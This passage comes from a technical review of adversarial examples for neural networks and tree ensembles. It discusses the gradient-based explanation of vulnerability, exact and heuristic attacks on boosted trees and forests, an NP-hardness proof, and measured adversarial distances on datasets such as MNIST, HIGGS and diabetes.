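Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, tested how far this estimate accounts for the failures of trained networks. They trained convolutional networks of one design on CIFAR-10, using either a gradient penalty or adversarial examples at varying strengths. They then attacked every network with invisible changes of at most 0.5 percent of the pixel range and recorded how often the decision changed. Networks with larger average gradients were more vulnerable, and nearly all the networks lay on the same curve relating gradient size to vulnerability, whatever the training method. The gradient penalty also protected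 against multi-step attacks about as well as adversarial training did.

This is good evidence for very small changes and for networks that share a design and a dataset. But the gradient norm is not a general measure of adversarial distance, because rescaling all the weights changes the norm, as it does confidence, without changing the decisions. To first order, a network's adversarial distance depends on the ratio of the score's magnitude to its gradient norm, $|f(x)| / \|\nabla f(x)\|_1$.

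### Larger images, larger gradients

Goodfellow and colleagues held the average size of a weight fixed, so they predicted that the effect of a small change would grow in proportion to the number of features $n$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this prediction. Engineers usually draw a unit's initial weights at random with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, which keeps the signal at a steady size from layer to layer. A unit connected to $d$ pixels therefore has weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the sum of their absolute values is about $d \cdot 1/\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{d}$. The estimate $\varepsilon \|\nabla L\|_1$ then grows with $\sqrt{d}$, not $d$.

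This growth does not depend on the norm if the attacker's limit is scaled to allow the same change per pixel. A change of $\varepsilon$ per pixel has an $\ell_p$ size of $\varepsilon d^{1/p}$, and a gradient with entries of size $g$ has a dual norm of $g d^{1/q}$. Since $1/p + 1/q = 1$, the product is always $\varepsilon g d$, which is about $\varepsilon \sqrt{d}$ when $g$ is near $1/\sqrt{d}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same rate for a broad class of untrained ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged.

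To test whether the growth persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks on each size. The largest images have 64 times as many pixels as the originals, so the theory predicts gradients about 8 times larger. After training, the average gradient norm grew linearly with $\sqrt{d}$, and the networks became more vulnerable, though their accuracy on ordinary images stayed the same. Copied pixels add no information and make the task no harder, so the extra vulnerability must come from the networks. Adversarial training reduced the growth, and eliminated it when strong enough.

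By contrast, Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers were about equally easy to fool, per pixel, on small digits and enlarged ones. This is probably because a support vector machine penalises large weights. When an image gains copies of its pixels, the classifier can spread the old weight over them, so each weight shrinks like $1/d$, which cancels the attacker's advantage from the extra pixels. The networks began with weights of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, and ordinary training did not shrink them enough to do the same.

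### What the estimate predicts for trees

Within a box, a tree ensemble's gradient is zero. The estimated rise in loss from a small change is therefore $\varepsilon \cdot 0 = 0$, whatever the ensemble, the input or the number of features. But a small change can raise the loss. In the four-leaf tree, raising the first feature of $(0.29, 0.5)$ by 0.01 flips the decision. If the true label is −1, Friedman's loss rises from 0.018 to 4.018.

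A first-order expansion describes a function in the limit of tiny steps, and it is correct for a tree, since a small enough step leaves the tree's score unchanged. But the gradient contains no information about where the box of constant score ends or what the score is outside that box.

The gradient also cannot be used to tell a fragile tree ensemble from a robust one, because it is zero almost everywhere for both. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) report exact ℓ∞ distances to the nearest adversarial example for two boosted models trained on MNIST. The average was 0.014 for the model trained in the ordinary way and 0.270 for the one trained for robustness. Penalising the gradient, which worked for neural networks, would have no effect on either model.

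Large gradients are therefore not necessary for vulnerability in general. They are necessary, in a weak sense, for models whose score is differentiable. Suppose a change $\delta$ flips the sign of such a score $f$. The score must have moved by at least $|f(x)|$, and it can move only as fast as its gradient allows, so

$$|f(x)| \leq \|\delta\|_\infty \cdot \max_{0 \leq t \leq 1} \|\nabla f(x + t\delta)\|_1.$$

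If the score is 2 and a change of ℓ∞ size 0.01 flips its sign, the gradient norm must reach at least 200 somewhere between the two inputs. The same bound holds for ReLU networks, whose score is continuous but has kinks. No experiment on networks could contradict this weak version of the gradient explanation, because it follows from continuity. Experiments can test the stronger claim that the gradient is already large at $x$, where the attacker starts. A tree ensemble's score changes only in jumps, so even the weak version fails there. A defender of the gradient explanation could replace the gradient with a finite-difference slope, measured over a step of fixed size, but that is a different quantity and calls for a different explanation.

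### An exact search on a small tree

The second claim, that gradients make adversarial examples easy to find, is true of networks. For trees, researchers had to find other methods, beginning with the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues. The program works as follows on the four-leaf tree and the negative input $(0,0)$.

Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be 1 if the altered input passes the tests $x_1 < 0.3$, $x_1 < 0.6$ and $x_2 < 0.4$, and 0 otherwise. Let $l_1, \dots, l_4$ mark which leaf is active, in the order of their scores −2, −1, +2 and +1. If the attacker wants the smallest ℓ1 change, the program is

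$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise} \quad & 1 - 0.3\,p_1 - 0.3\,p_2 - 0.4\,p_3 \\
\text{subject to} \quad & p_1 \leq p_2, \qquad l_1 + l_2 + l_3 + l_4 = 1, \\
& l_1 = p_1, \qquad l_2 + l_3 \leq p_2 \leq 1 - l_4, \qquad l_2 \leq p_3 \leq 1 - l_3, \\
& -2\,l_1 - l_2 + 2\,l_3 + l_4 \geq 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the distance, which equals 0 at $(0,0)$, where all three tests are true. Failing the test $x_1 < 0.3$ adds 0.3 to the distance, failing $x_1 < 0.6$ as well adds another 0.3, and failing $x_2 < 0.4$ adds 0.4. The third line requires the active leaf to match the results of the tests on its path, and the last line requires that the score no longer be negative.

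Two positive leaves are candidates for the minimum distance. The leaf with score +1 requires $p_1 = p_2 = 0$ and allows $p_3 = 1$, which gives an ℓ1 distance of 0.6. The leaf with score +2 requires $p_1 = 0$, $p_2 = 1$ and $p_3 = 0$, which gives 0.7, so the first leaf gives the exact ℓ1 answer. For the ℓ2 norm, only the objective changes. It becomes the squared distance $0.52 - 0.09\,p_1 - 0.27\,p_2 - 0.16\,p_3$. The squared distances are 0.36 for the first leaf and 0.25 for the second, so the second is closer, at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5.

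A second tree has its own leaf variables and can share tests with the first. For instance, the stump that splits at $x_2 < 0.2$ adds a variable $p_4$ with the constraint $p_4 \leq p_3$, and adds its leaf values to the sum in the last line. A large ensemble has too many combinations for the solver to list, so it first lets the 0-or-1 unknowns take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the distance. Then it fixes one unknown at 0 and at 1 in turn, and drops any branch whose bound is worse than the best solution so far. None of these steps uses the gradient of the score.

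Kantchelian and colleagues also devised a faster, approximate method for the ℓ0 norm. It computes the score that would result from moving any one feature into any of its intervals, makes the single move that shifts the score most toward the opposite decision, and repeats until the decision flips. Each step visits every node of the ensemble at most once, and the method was fast enough to generate more than 11 million altered inputs for training.

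### Why the search is hard in the worst case

Kantchelian and colleagues' proof of NP-completeness uses 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or", such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

The proof turns any such formula into a tree ensemble:

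1. Each variable becomes a feature, which counts as true if its value exceeds 0.5.
2. Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three features in turn. Exactly one path makes the clause false. For the clause above, it is the path on which $a$ is false, $b$ is true and $c$ is false.
3. If there are $m$ clauses, the leaf at the end of that path has the value $-m$, and every other leaf has the value +1.

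An assignment that satisfies all the clauses gets a score of $m$. If any clause is false, the score is at most $-m + (m - 1) = -1$. The ensemble therefore gives some input a positive score exactly when the formula has a solution. A method that could quickly find an input with a positive score in any tree ensemble that has one would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

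The proof does not show that trees are protected from adversarial examples, since it applies equally to formulas with and without solutions. If the formula has no solution, the ensemble never gives a positive score and so has no adversarial examples. If it has one, some input flips the decision, however long a computer might need to find it. It is hard to tell these cases apart for every possible ensemble, including artificial ones that no learning algorithm would produce. Kantchelian and colleagues raised the possibility that ensembles from ordinary training are easy to fool in practice.

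The attacker also has an easier task than in the proof, where the hard part is finding any positive input. With a trained classifier, the attacker can use any correctly classified example of the other class as a first answer, and then only has to find a closer one.

Running times confirm that the nearest adversarial example can be hard to find even when it is close to the input. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of ordinary boosted models, the exact solver needed 0.013 seconds per input on a small breast-cancer dataset, where the average ℓ∞ distance was 0.222. It took longest on HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset with 10.5 million training examples, where it needed 52 minutes per input and the average distance was 0.004, among the smallest in the tests.

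### Searching along directions

An attacker who sees only the model's decisions faces the same obstacle with networks as with trees, since a label stays constant until it suddenly changes. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) avoids this obstacle by minimising $g(\theta)$, the distance from $x$ to the first point in direction $\theta$ where the decision changes. Unlike the label, $g$ is a real number that usually changes only a little when the direction does.

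The attack runs as follows:

1. It chooses a first direction, for example towards an input from another class.
2. It tries points at increasing distances until the label changes, then halves the interval repeatedly to locate the boundary.
3. It nudges the direction at random by a small amount, measures $g$ again, and uses the difference to estimate a slope. It averages 20 such estimates to reduce noise.
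4. It turns the direction so as to reduce $g$, and goes back to the third step.

So the attack does use slopes, but they are slopes of the distance with respect to the direction, and a tree ensemble can have these even though its score has none. For the four-leaf tree and the input $(0,0)$, an ℓ2 search would meet these values of $g$:

| Angle from the $x_1$ axis | 0° | 20° | 34° | 45° | 53° | 70° |
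|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

A search that starts at 45° moves to 53° and finds the exact distance of 0.5. One that starts at 20° moves to 0° and stops at a distance of 0.6, because any small turn from there increases the distance.

For trees, $g$ can be discontinuous, an exception that Cheng and colleagues allow for by calling it "usually continuous". From the point $(0, 0.5)$, a ray that slopes gently downwards enters the box with score +2 at or above its corner $(0.3, 0.4)$, at a distance of up to 0.32. A slightly steeper ray misses the corner and continues to $x_1 = 0.6$, so the distance jumps to 0.63. Their proof that the search converges assumes that $g$ is smooth, which boxes with sharp corners do not guarantee.

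The search still worked in practice. Cheng and colleagues trained boosted trees to 98.09 percent accuracy on MNIST and found adversarial examples for them with about 30,000 queries per image. They described this as the first demonstration that boosted trees are vulnerable, though Kantchelian and colleagues had published one three years earlier.

### Searching among leaves

Zhang and colleagues argued that attacks which follow the boundary often get stuck on trees because the boundary is so rugged. Their method works with leaves instead of moving continuously through the input space. Each input activates one leaf in every tree, so an ensemble of $K$ trees assigns it a list of $K$ leaves, which they call a leaf tuple. A tuple is valid if the boxes of its leaves overlap. The overlap is itself a box, so the point in it closest to $x$ is easy to compute.

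The attack starts from a misclassified input. At each step it considers the valid tuples that differ from the current one in a single leaf and still give the wrong decision, and moves to the one closest to $x$. It stops when no replacement reduces the distance. Only trees whose boxes touch the current point can offer such a replacement, so there are few candidates to check. On the four-leaf tree, an attacker at $(0.6, 0)$ can swap the leaf with score +1 for the leaf with score +2, which reduces the distance from 0.6 to 0.5 in one step. The direction search would first have to increase the distance to 0.72.

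On an MNIST model with 200 trees for each of the ten digits, the leaf search took 0.237 seconds per image, compared with 375 seconds for the exact solver, and found changes whose ℓ∞ size averaged 2.07 times the minimum. *Sign-OPT* (2019), a more efficient successor to Cheng's method, found changes 13.93 times the minimum size, so its result alone would make the model seem about fourteen times as robust as it is. On random forests, the leaf search came within 7 percent of the minimum ℓ2 distance on several datasets and matched it on some.

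### Giving the trees a gradient

Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, made gradient descent possible by attacking a smoothed copy of the ensemble. They replaced each yes-or-no test on a feature $x_j$ with a gradual one,

$$Q(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_j - v)/(\tau \sigma_j)}},$$

where $v$ is the threshold, $\sigma_j$ is the feature's standard deviation in the training data, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how gradual the change is. An input now goes partly down both branches. Each leaf counts in proportion to the product of the values along its path, and the smoothed score is the weighted sum of the leaves. This score has a gradient everywhere, and the attacker follows it and then tries the altered input on the original trees.

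The temperature is hard to set. For an input 0.01 below a threshold, the gradual test has a slope of about 20 if $\tau\sigma_j$ is 0.01, about 0.05 if it is 0.001, and effectively zero if it is 0.0001, which leaves the attacker with no useful gradient. Too much smoothing makes the copy differ so much from the trees that inputs that fool the copy often don't fool the trees. In Castiglione and colleagues' tests, a temperature of 0.1 usually did better than 0.001, while a temperature of 1 did badly on a credit-rating dataset. Adding random noise to one feature at a time also helped, since even the smoothed surface has long flat stretches where pure gradient descent stops.

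With these adjustments, the attack reduced the accuracy of a random forest that predicted salaries from 77.6 percent to 7.1 percent. Random changes of the same permitted size reduced it to 43.7 percent. The limit was generous, as each feature could move by 20 percentile points of its distribution in the training data. *GenAttack*, a genetic algorithm that uses no gradients, reduced the same forest's accuracy to 7.6 percent. On a boosted model for credit ratings, GenAttack did clearly better, leaving 25.4 percent accuracy where the smoothed attack left 42.3 percent, but the smoothed attack ran more than 100 times faster.

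The success of smoothing is evidence that gradients help an attacker search for adversarial examples, but not that they make trees vulnerable. The gradient of a smoothed copy can quickly lead an attacker to the right region, which suggests that the jumps in a trained ensemble follow a broader trend that survives smoothing. The trees misclassify the altered inputs whether or not a smoothed copy exists. The attacker can also make the copy's gradient at a given input large or practically zero by choosing the temperature. This does not change the original ensemble's adversarial distance, so the copy's gradient cannot be the cause of that distance.

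### Networks with hidden gradients

Several early defences for neural networks made the gradient useless to an attacker, on purpose or by accident. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few levels before the network processes it. The whole model is then piecewise constant in the original pixels, like a tree ensemble, so its gradient is zero wherever it is defined and gives the fast gradient sign method no direction to follow. Researchers call such gradients masked or obfuscated.

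In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner argued that these defences gave a false sense of security. Gradient-based attacks had failed because the search was poor, and the defenders mistook this for robustness. The three researchers used differentiable approximations to reconstruct the missing gradients, then successfully attacked the defended networks. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* cites five defences from 2017 and 2018 that relied on obfuscated gradients and failed against their attack.

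Defended networks and tree ensembles can both have a zero gradient at an input and an adversarial example close by, but defended networks are weaker evidence against the gradient explanation. The rounding is applied to an ordinary network with large gradients, which was vulnerable before anyone added the defence. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use this point to argue that their theory, which assumes differentiability, also matters for networks with masked gradients, because attacks built from differentiable networks also defeat masked ones. A supporter of the gradient explanation can therefore say that the defence only hides the real cause.

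The same reply does not work for trees, because a random forest or a boosted ensemble is not derived from a differentiable model. The learning algorithm chooses the thresholds and leaf values directly. The smoothed copy is made after training, and its gradients depend on a temperature that the attacker picks.

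## Measured adversarial distances of forests and boosted trees

The best-known measurements of how close adversarial examples usually lie to a tree ensemble's inputs come from Kantchelian and colleagues. They trained seven classifiers to distinguish handwritten 2s from handwritten 6s and compared the smallest input changes that fooled each one.

### Seven models and one pair of digits

They used every 2 and every 6 in MNIST, with 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images. To get the best possible classifier of each type, they chose the settings that made the fewest errors on the test images.

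| Model | Details | Test error | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1,000 trees of depth 4 | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest | 80 trees of depth up to 22 | 0.20% | exact |
| Linear, ℓ1 penalty | logistic regression | 1.5% | exact |
| Linear, ℓ2 penalty | logistic regression | 1.5% | exact |
| Shallow maxout model | two groups of 30 linear functions | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network | hidden layers of 60, 60 and 30 units | 0.25% | upper bounds |
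| RBF-SVM | bell-shaped functions around training images | 0.25% | upper bounds |

An ℓ1 penalty is proportional to the sum of a linear model's absolute weights and drives many of them to zero, while an ℓ2 penalty is proportional to the sum of their squares and leaves the weights more evenly spread. The maxout model is a very shallow neural network whose score is the largest of thirty linear functions minus the largest of thirty others. The RBF-SVM is a support vector machine whose score is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions, each centred on a training image.

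An error rate of 0.25 percent on 1,990 images is five mistakes, and 0.20 percent is four. The five nonlinear models are therefore almost equally accurate, so differences in accuracy cannot explain any large difference in adversarial distance.

Kantchelian and colleagues then picked 100 test images that all the models classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that flipped each model's decision under each of the four norms. The solver gave exact answers for five models. For the neural network and the RBF-SVM, they used gradient descent under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, while under ℓ0 they changed one pixel at a time after trying a grid of values for it.

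The random forest and the boosted trees were the easiest models to fool in every norm, easier even than the linear models. The neural network and the maxout model were about equally hard to fool. The RBF-SVM seemed to be the hardest, which agreed with Goodfellow and colleagues' findings for RBF networks. Among the linear models, the ℓ1-penalized one was clearly easier to fool than the ℓ2-penalized one. Kantchelian and colleagues attributed this to its few large weights, since a small change to a heavily weighted pixel changes the score a lot.

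They published the distances as box plots, but *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* gives averages for a boosted model with the same number of trees, depth and step size. Over 100 images, the exact distance averaged 0.064 under ℓ∞ (about 16 grey levels), 0.182 under ℓ2 and 0.721 under ℓ1. The ℓ1 figure means the attacker's changes added up to less than turning one pixel from white to black.

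Kantchelian and colleagues argued against the linear explanation on the grounds that boosted trees are extremely nonlinear and yet "even more susceptible to evasion than neural networks". The rest of the ranking also fits poorly with the idea that nonlinearity protects a model, because the RBF-SVM and the trees are both far from linear but ranked at opposite ends, with the linear models in between.

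### How far to trust the ranking

The ranking is least secure for the neural network and the RBF-SVM, whose true distances may lie below the reported upper bounds and could be smaller than the trees'. An attack can greatly overestimate the minimum distance. On the boosted model with the same settings, the direction search of Cheng and colleagues stopped at an average ℓ∞ size of 0.168, 2.6 times the exact distance. A gradient search may well do better on a smooth network, but Kantchelian and colleagues report no test of this. They could have tested it by running the gradient search on the maxout model, whose exact distances they knew.

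The comparison with the maxout model avoids this problem because that model's distances are exact. A weak attack therefore cannot explain why the trees were easier to fool than the maxout model in all four norms. The maxout model has the same test error as the forest, and its score is continuous and piecewise linear, like that of a ReLU network. On this task, then, trees are more brittle than one kind of shallow network. They are probably more brittle than the deeper network too, but the experiment does not prove it.

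Choosing the settings on the test images slightly inflates every model's accuracy but probably has little effect on the distances. A more serious limitation is that each type of model appears only once or twice. The two linear models have the same form and error rate, but the choice of penalty clearly affected how easily they could be fooled. Settings that barely affect accuracy can evidently have a large effect on adversarial distance, so a forest or a network with other settings might have ranked differently.

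One conference reviewer's main criticism of the paper by Kantchelian and colleagues was that all the evidence came from MNIST. Another suspected that the boosted trees relied on only a few pixels, and that any classifier that selects features, linear or not, would therefore be brittle. This reviewer wondered what would happen on a dataset with few features, all of similar weight.

MNIST's pixels are also nearly black and white, so a tree can put its threshold almost anywhere between the ink and background values without losing accuracy. If the threshold is near the background value, an attacker can cross it with a tiny change.

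These objections bear on the claim that trees are worse than other models. They are a much weaker defense of the claim that only nearly linear models are vulnerable, because small adversarial distances for trees refute that claim even if a network's distances are smaller. The solver proved that the trees' distances are small, at least on these two digits.

### Other datasets and larger models

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* reports ℓ∞ distances for ordinary boosted trees on eleven datasets. It rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1, so a distance of 0.01 is one percent of a feature's range. It gives upper bounds from Cheng's attack for all the models and exact distances for five. The exact method could not handle the other models, either because they had more than two classes or because they were so large that the solver ran out of time.

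Zhang and colleagues later computed exact distances for several of the missing datasets, but used only 50 test inputs for the slowest ones. They took their models from another paper by several of the same researchers, so these models are similar but perhaps not identical. In the table, covtype is about types of forest cover, cod-rna is about RNA sequences, ijcnn1 comes from a competition, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

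| Dataset | Features | Accuracy | Upper bound | Exact distance | Exact distance, similar model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 8 | 77.3% | 0.060 | 0.047 | 0.056 |
| cod-rna | 8 | 96.5% | 0.053 | 0.034 | – |
| breast-cancer | 10 | 96.4% | 0.215 | 0.201 | 0.222 |
| ijcnn1 | 22 | 98.0% | 0.047 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| HIGGS | 28 | 76.0% | 0.014 | – | 0.004 |
| covtype | 54 | 87.7% | 0.061 | – | 0.028 |
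| webspam | 254 | 99.2% | 0.024 | – | 0.0008 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 784 | 99.8% | 0.168 | 0.064 | 0.065 |
| MNIST, ten digits | 784 | 98.0% | 0.072 | – | 0.014 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 90.3% | 0.049 | – | 0.013 |

The attack comes close to the true minimum on small models, overshooting by 7 percent on the four-tree breast-cancer model. The gap is much larger on bigger models, where the attack's upper bound is about 2 times the exact distance on covtype, 3.5 times on HIGGS, 5 times on MNIST and 30 times on webspam. Differences between the models may explain some of this gap, but probably not much, because the two columns of exact distances differ by less than a fifth wherever both have a figure.

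Researchers who relied on the attack would therefore have badly underestimated how vulnerable large tree ensembles are. An ℓ∞ change of 0.072 is about 18 grey levels, and the paper already describes such changes as noise imperceptible to the human eye. The exact figure of 0.014 is less than 4 grey levels.

Relying on the attack's upper bounds would also put the datasets in the wrong order. The bounds make the ten-digit MNIST model look slightly more robust than the diabetes model, but Zhang and colleagues' exact distances show that it is four times easier to fool. Studying how adversarial distance depends on the number of features requires exact distances, because the attack's error tends to grow with the size of the problem.

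The same error makes it hard to say how the number of trees affects robustness. On MNIST, increasing a boosted ensemble from 20 trees to 200 raised accuracy from 96.6 to 98.0 percent and the upper bound from 0.033 to 0.072. On webspam the upper bound more than doubled between 10 trees and 100, while on covtype it fell from 0.066 to 0.055 between 20 and 200. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* concludes that larger models are generally more robust on the two image datasets. But the upper bound could also rise because the attack gets worse as ensembles grow, even if the exact distance stayed constant or fell.

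Boosted trees on MNIST fail after an average change of 0.014 per pixel, measured exactly, which is only twice the 0.007 that fooled GoogLeNet in the 2014 example. An invisible change can evidently cause an error without a deep network or a detailed photograph. This is also relevant to Tanay and Griffin's contrast between visible changes to digits and invisible changes to photographs.

Single decision trees also have small adversarial distances, so boosting is not the cause. Their average exact ℓ∞ distance was 0.060 on diabetes, 0.096 on ionosphere (34 features) and 0.173 on breast-cancer. Heuristic attacks can overestimate the distance even for a single tree. An early method by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, which greedily searches for a nearby leaf with a different label, needed an average change of 0.206 on diabetes, more than three times the minimum.

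Random forests were somewhat harder to fool in the same paper. Their exact distances averaged 0.072 on diabetes, 0.244 on breast-cancer and 0.121 on MNIST 2 against 6, compared with 0.047, 0.201 and 0.064 for the boosted trees. Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, found that forests had the larger median exact distance on seven of eight datasets. The exception was the task of distinguishing 2s from 4s, where the median was 0.0098 for the forest and 0.032 for the boosted trees. The comparison is uneven, however, because the forests were less accurate on all eight datasets.

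### Small distances with few features

Distances are also small on datasets with few features, which the reviewer asked about. Two datasets in the table have only eight features, and Devos and colleagues tested one with five, a speech-sound dataset called phoneme. Its median exact distance was 0.032 for boosted trees and 0.056 for a forest.

They also fit poorly with the linear explanation, because eight features give only a few small changes to add up. As a rough comparison, the earlier linear model with $n$ equal weights and randomly cancelling terms had an ℓ∞ distance of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for features at −1 or +1, which becomes $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ on a scale from 0 to 1.

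| Dataset | Features | Yardstick | Measured for boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| phoneme | 5 | 0.22 | 0.032 (median) |
| cod-rna | 8 | 0.18 | 0.034 |
| HIGGS | 28 | 0.094 | 0.004 |
| MNIST, ten digits | 784 | 0.018 | 0.014 |

On MNIST the measured distance is close to the yardstick, so the number of pixels might be enough to explain the trees' failures there, provided that steps can add up as linear terms do. On the other three datasets the measured distances are 5 to 24 times smaller than the yardstick, so something other than a large number of features has to account for most of the difference.

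A comparison between norms supports this. Any change that flips a decision must move at least one feature by the ℓ∞ distance or more. For single trees on diabetes, the average ℓ∞ distance was 0.060 and the average ℓ1 distance was 0.075, so one feature accounts for at least 80 percent of the smallest ℓ1 change on average. For boosted trees on cod-rna, the distances were 0.034 and 0.059, so one feature accounts for at least 58 percent. Most of the change comes from moving one feature a short way, with little accumulation across features.

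These cases call for caution, however, because a small number on a scale from 0 to 1 can be a large change relative to most of the data. The scale runs from a feature's lowest value to its highest, so a few extreme values can squeeze the rest into a small part of it. If most values lie within a tenth of the range, a change of 0.034 covers about a third of the range those values occupy. A linear model would also be easier to fool on such data than the yardstick suggests, because the yardstick is based on features at the ends of their range.

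Another difficulty is that the classes may overlap, since the boosted trees were right only 77 percent of the time on diabetes and 76 percent on HIGGS. If the classes do overlap, even a very good decision boundary has to run through regions full of data. A small change to an input may then make the other class truly more likely, in which case the changed decision is not an error. People can check for this by looking at an altered digit, but not by looking at eight numbers about a patient.

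Zhang and colleagues tested a method by Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues that helps show how serious this difficulty is. It is a weak attack because it searches only boxes that contain a training example of another class. But the distance it finds shows roughly how far an input is from a region where the training data support another class.

| Average ℓ∞ distance | diabetes | ijcnn1 | covtype | HIGGS | webspam | MNIST |
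|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest adversarial example | 0.056 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.004 | 0.0008 | 0.014 |
| Nearest box found with a training example of another class | 0.113 | 0.074 | 0.086 | 0.099 | 0.051 | 0.983 |

The two distances differ by a factor of only 2 on diabetes, so overlap between the classes of patients may explain much of that model's apparent brittleness. The classes also overlap on HIGGS, but the factor there is 25, so the adversarial examples lie much closer to the inputs than training examples of the wrong class do. The factor is about 64 on webspam and 70 on MNIST. In the HIGGS, webspam and MNIST models, the nearest adversarial examples must mostly lie in boxes that contained no training example of the wrong class to justify the label.

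Such boxes are plentiful even with few features. Devos and colleagues counted the valid combinations of leaves, one from each tree, in small boosted ensembles trained on California house prices, a dataset with eight features and about 20,600 examples. They found 62,248 combinations with six trees of depth at most 5, and 385,214 with eight trees. Ensembles in practical use are far larger, so training examples can occupy only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

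Devos and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples exploit combinations of leaves unlike any that occurred in training. To test this, they compared the leaves each new input reached with those reached by every correctly classified training example that had the same predicted label. The input's score was the number of trees in which its leaf differed from that of the closest match, and a high score marked the input as suspicious. Over eight datasets and three kinds of tree ensemble, this score separated adversarial examples from ordinary inputs better overall than the four other methods they tried.

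Adversarial changes moved the input to a different leaf in many more of the trees than random changes with the same ℓ∞ size and the same number of altered features. The difference was smallest on datasets with few features, such as phoneme, where a random change is more likely to alter a feature that many trees use.

The results are consistent with the errors occurring in boxes without data, but they do not show that unusual combinations cause the errors. A change that flips the decision has to replace leaves that favour the right class with leaves that favour the wrong one, and that alone would increase the count somewhat.

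### Confident mistakes

The nearest adversarial example lies just across the decision boundary, where the score is close to zero and the model's confidence is low, so it reveals little about how badly a tree ensemble can go wrong. Devos and colleagues computed the nearest adversarial example for 500 correctly classified test inputs at a time, then also searched for adversarial examples with changes of up to two and five times the median distance.

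For the phoneme dataset, they report the model's uncertainty as $1 - |2p - 1|$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the positive class. This measure is 1 for an even guess and 0 for complete certainty, and half of it is the probability that the model assigns to the class it does not predict. Their averages, converted to this probability, are as follows.

| Input | Average confidence in the predicted class |
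|---|---|
| Ordinary test inputs | 99.2% |
| Nearest adversarial examples | 66% |
| Adversarial examples within five times the median distance | 99.6% |

With the larger changes, the model was slightly more confident in its wrong answers than it usually was on ordinary inputs. For the boosted trees, five times the median is 0.16 of each feature's range. That is a large change for five features, and it may have changed the true class of some inputs.

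The pictures in Devos and colleagues' paper weaken this doubt. They show altered digits for a model that tells 2s from 4s, and altered clothes for one that tells pullovers from coats. On the 4s and all the clothes, the altered pixels are hard to see even with the larger changes, yet the boosted trees assign the wrong label with very high confidence.

Goodfellow and colleagues linked confident mistakes to linearity, and took the low confidence of RBF networks on altered inputs as a sign of immunity. Boosted trees are as nonlinear as RBF networks, but they still make confident mistakes. Their score changes only in jumps, yet within a few times the adversarial distance it can go from near certainty in the right class to near certainty in the wrong one.

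## Whether step functions can add up small changes as linear models do

Kantchelian and colleagues used their measurements as an argument against the linear explanation, but they gave the argument only a sentence. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Tree ensembles have adversarial examples.
2. Tree ensembles are not linear.
3. Therefore a model does not have to be linear to have adversarial examples.

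This conclusion contradicts the claim that near-linearity is necessary for adversarial examples, but not the claim that it is sufficient. Near-linearity could still be the main cause of failures in neural networks. Ruling that out would require the further premise that trees and networks fail for the same reason, which Kantchelian and colleagues do not defend.

The measured distances support the first premise well. The second is less clear than it looks, because a linear model is both proportional and additive. Proportional means that moving a feature twice as far changes the score by twice as much, and additive means that the effects of moving several features add up. Step functions are not proportional, but a sum of them can be additive. Goodfellow and colleagues relied on additivity when they argued that many tiny changes combine into a large one.

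### The worst case for boosted stumps

Andriushchenko and Hein derived the exact effect of the worst ℓ∞ change on an ensemble of decision stumps. Each stump splits on one feature, so all the stumps that split on feature $k$ can be collected into a single function $F_k(x_k)$. The score is then $F(x) = \sum_k F_k(x_k)$. If the true label $y$ is −1 or +1, the decision is correct when $yF(x)$ is positive, and an attacker wants to make this quantity as low as possible. The derivation shows that

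$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} yF(x+\delta) \;=\; \sum_k \; \min_{|\delta_k| \leq \varepsilon} yF_k(x_k + \delta_k).$$

The left side is one problem with as many unknowns as there are features. The right side is a separate, easy problem for each feature. The two sides are equal because the ℓ∞ limit gives every feature its own allowance of $\varepsilon$, so moving one feature uses up nothing that another could have used. Also, no term in the sum depends on more than one feature, so the best move for a feature is the same whatever the attacker does to the rest. (Under ℓ1 or ℓ2 the features share a single budget, and the problem no longer splits up this way.)

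Let $D_k(\varepsilon)$ be the largest fall in $yF_k$ that the attacker can cause by moving feature $k$ by at most $\varepsilon$. The worst score within the limit is then

$$yF(x) - \sum_k D_k(\varepsilon).$$

In a linear model, $D_k(\varepsilon)$ is $\varepsilon |w_k|$, and the sum is $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$, which determines the model's ℓ∞ distance. In a stump ensemble, $D_k$ is a step function that stays at zero until $\varepsilon$ reaches a threshold where crossing lowers the score, then jumps, and may jump again at larger $\varepsilon$. To compute it, Andriushchenko and Hein sort the thresholds within reach and keep a running total of the jumps. To find the exact adversarial distance, they raise $\varepsilon$ through the gaps between the input and the thresholds, smallest first, and stop when the worst score is no longer positive.

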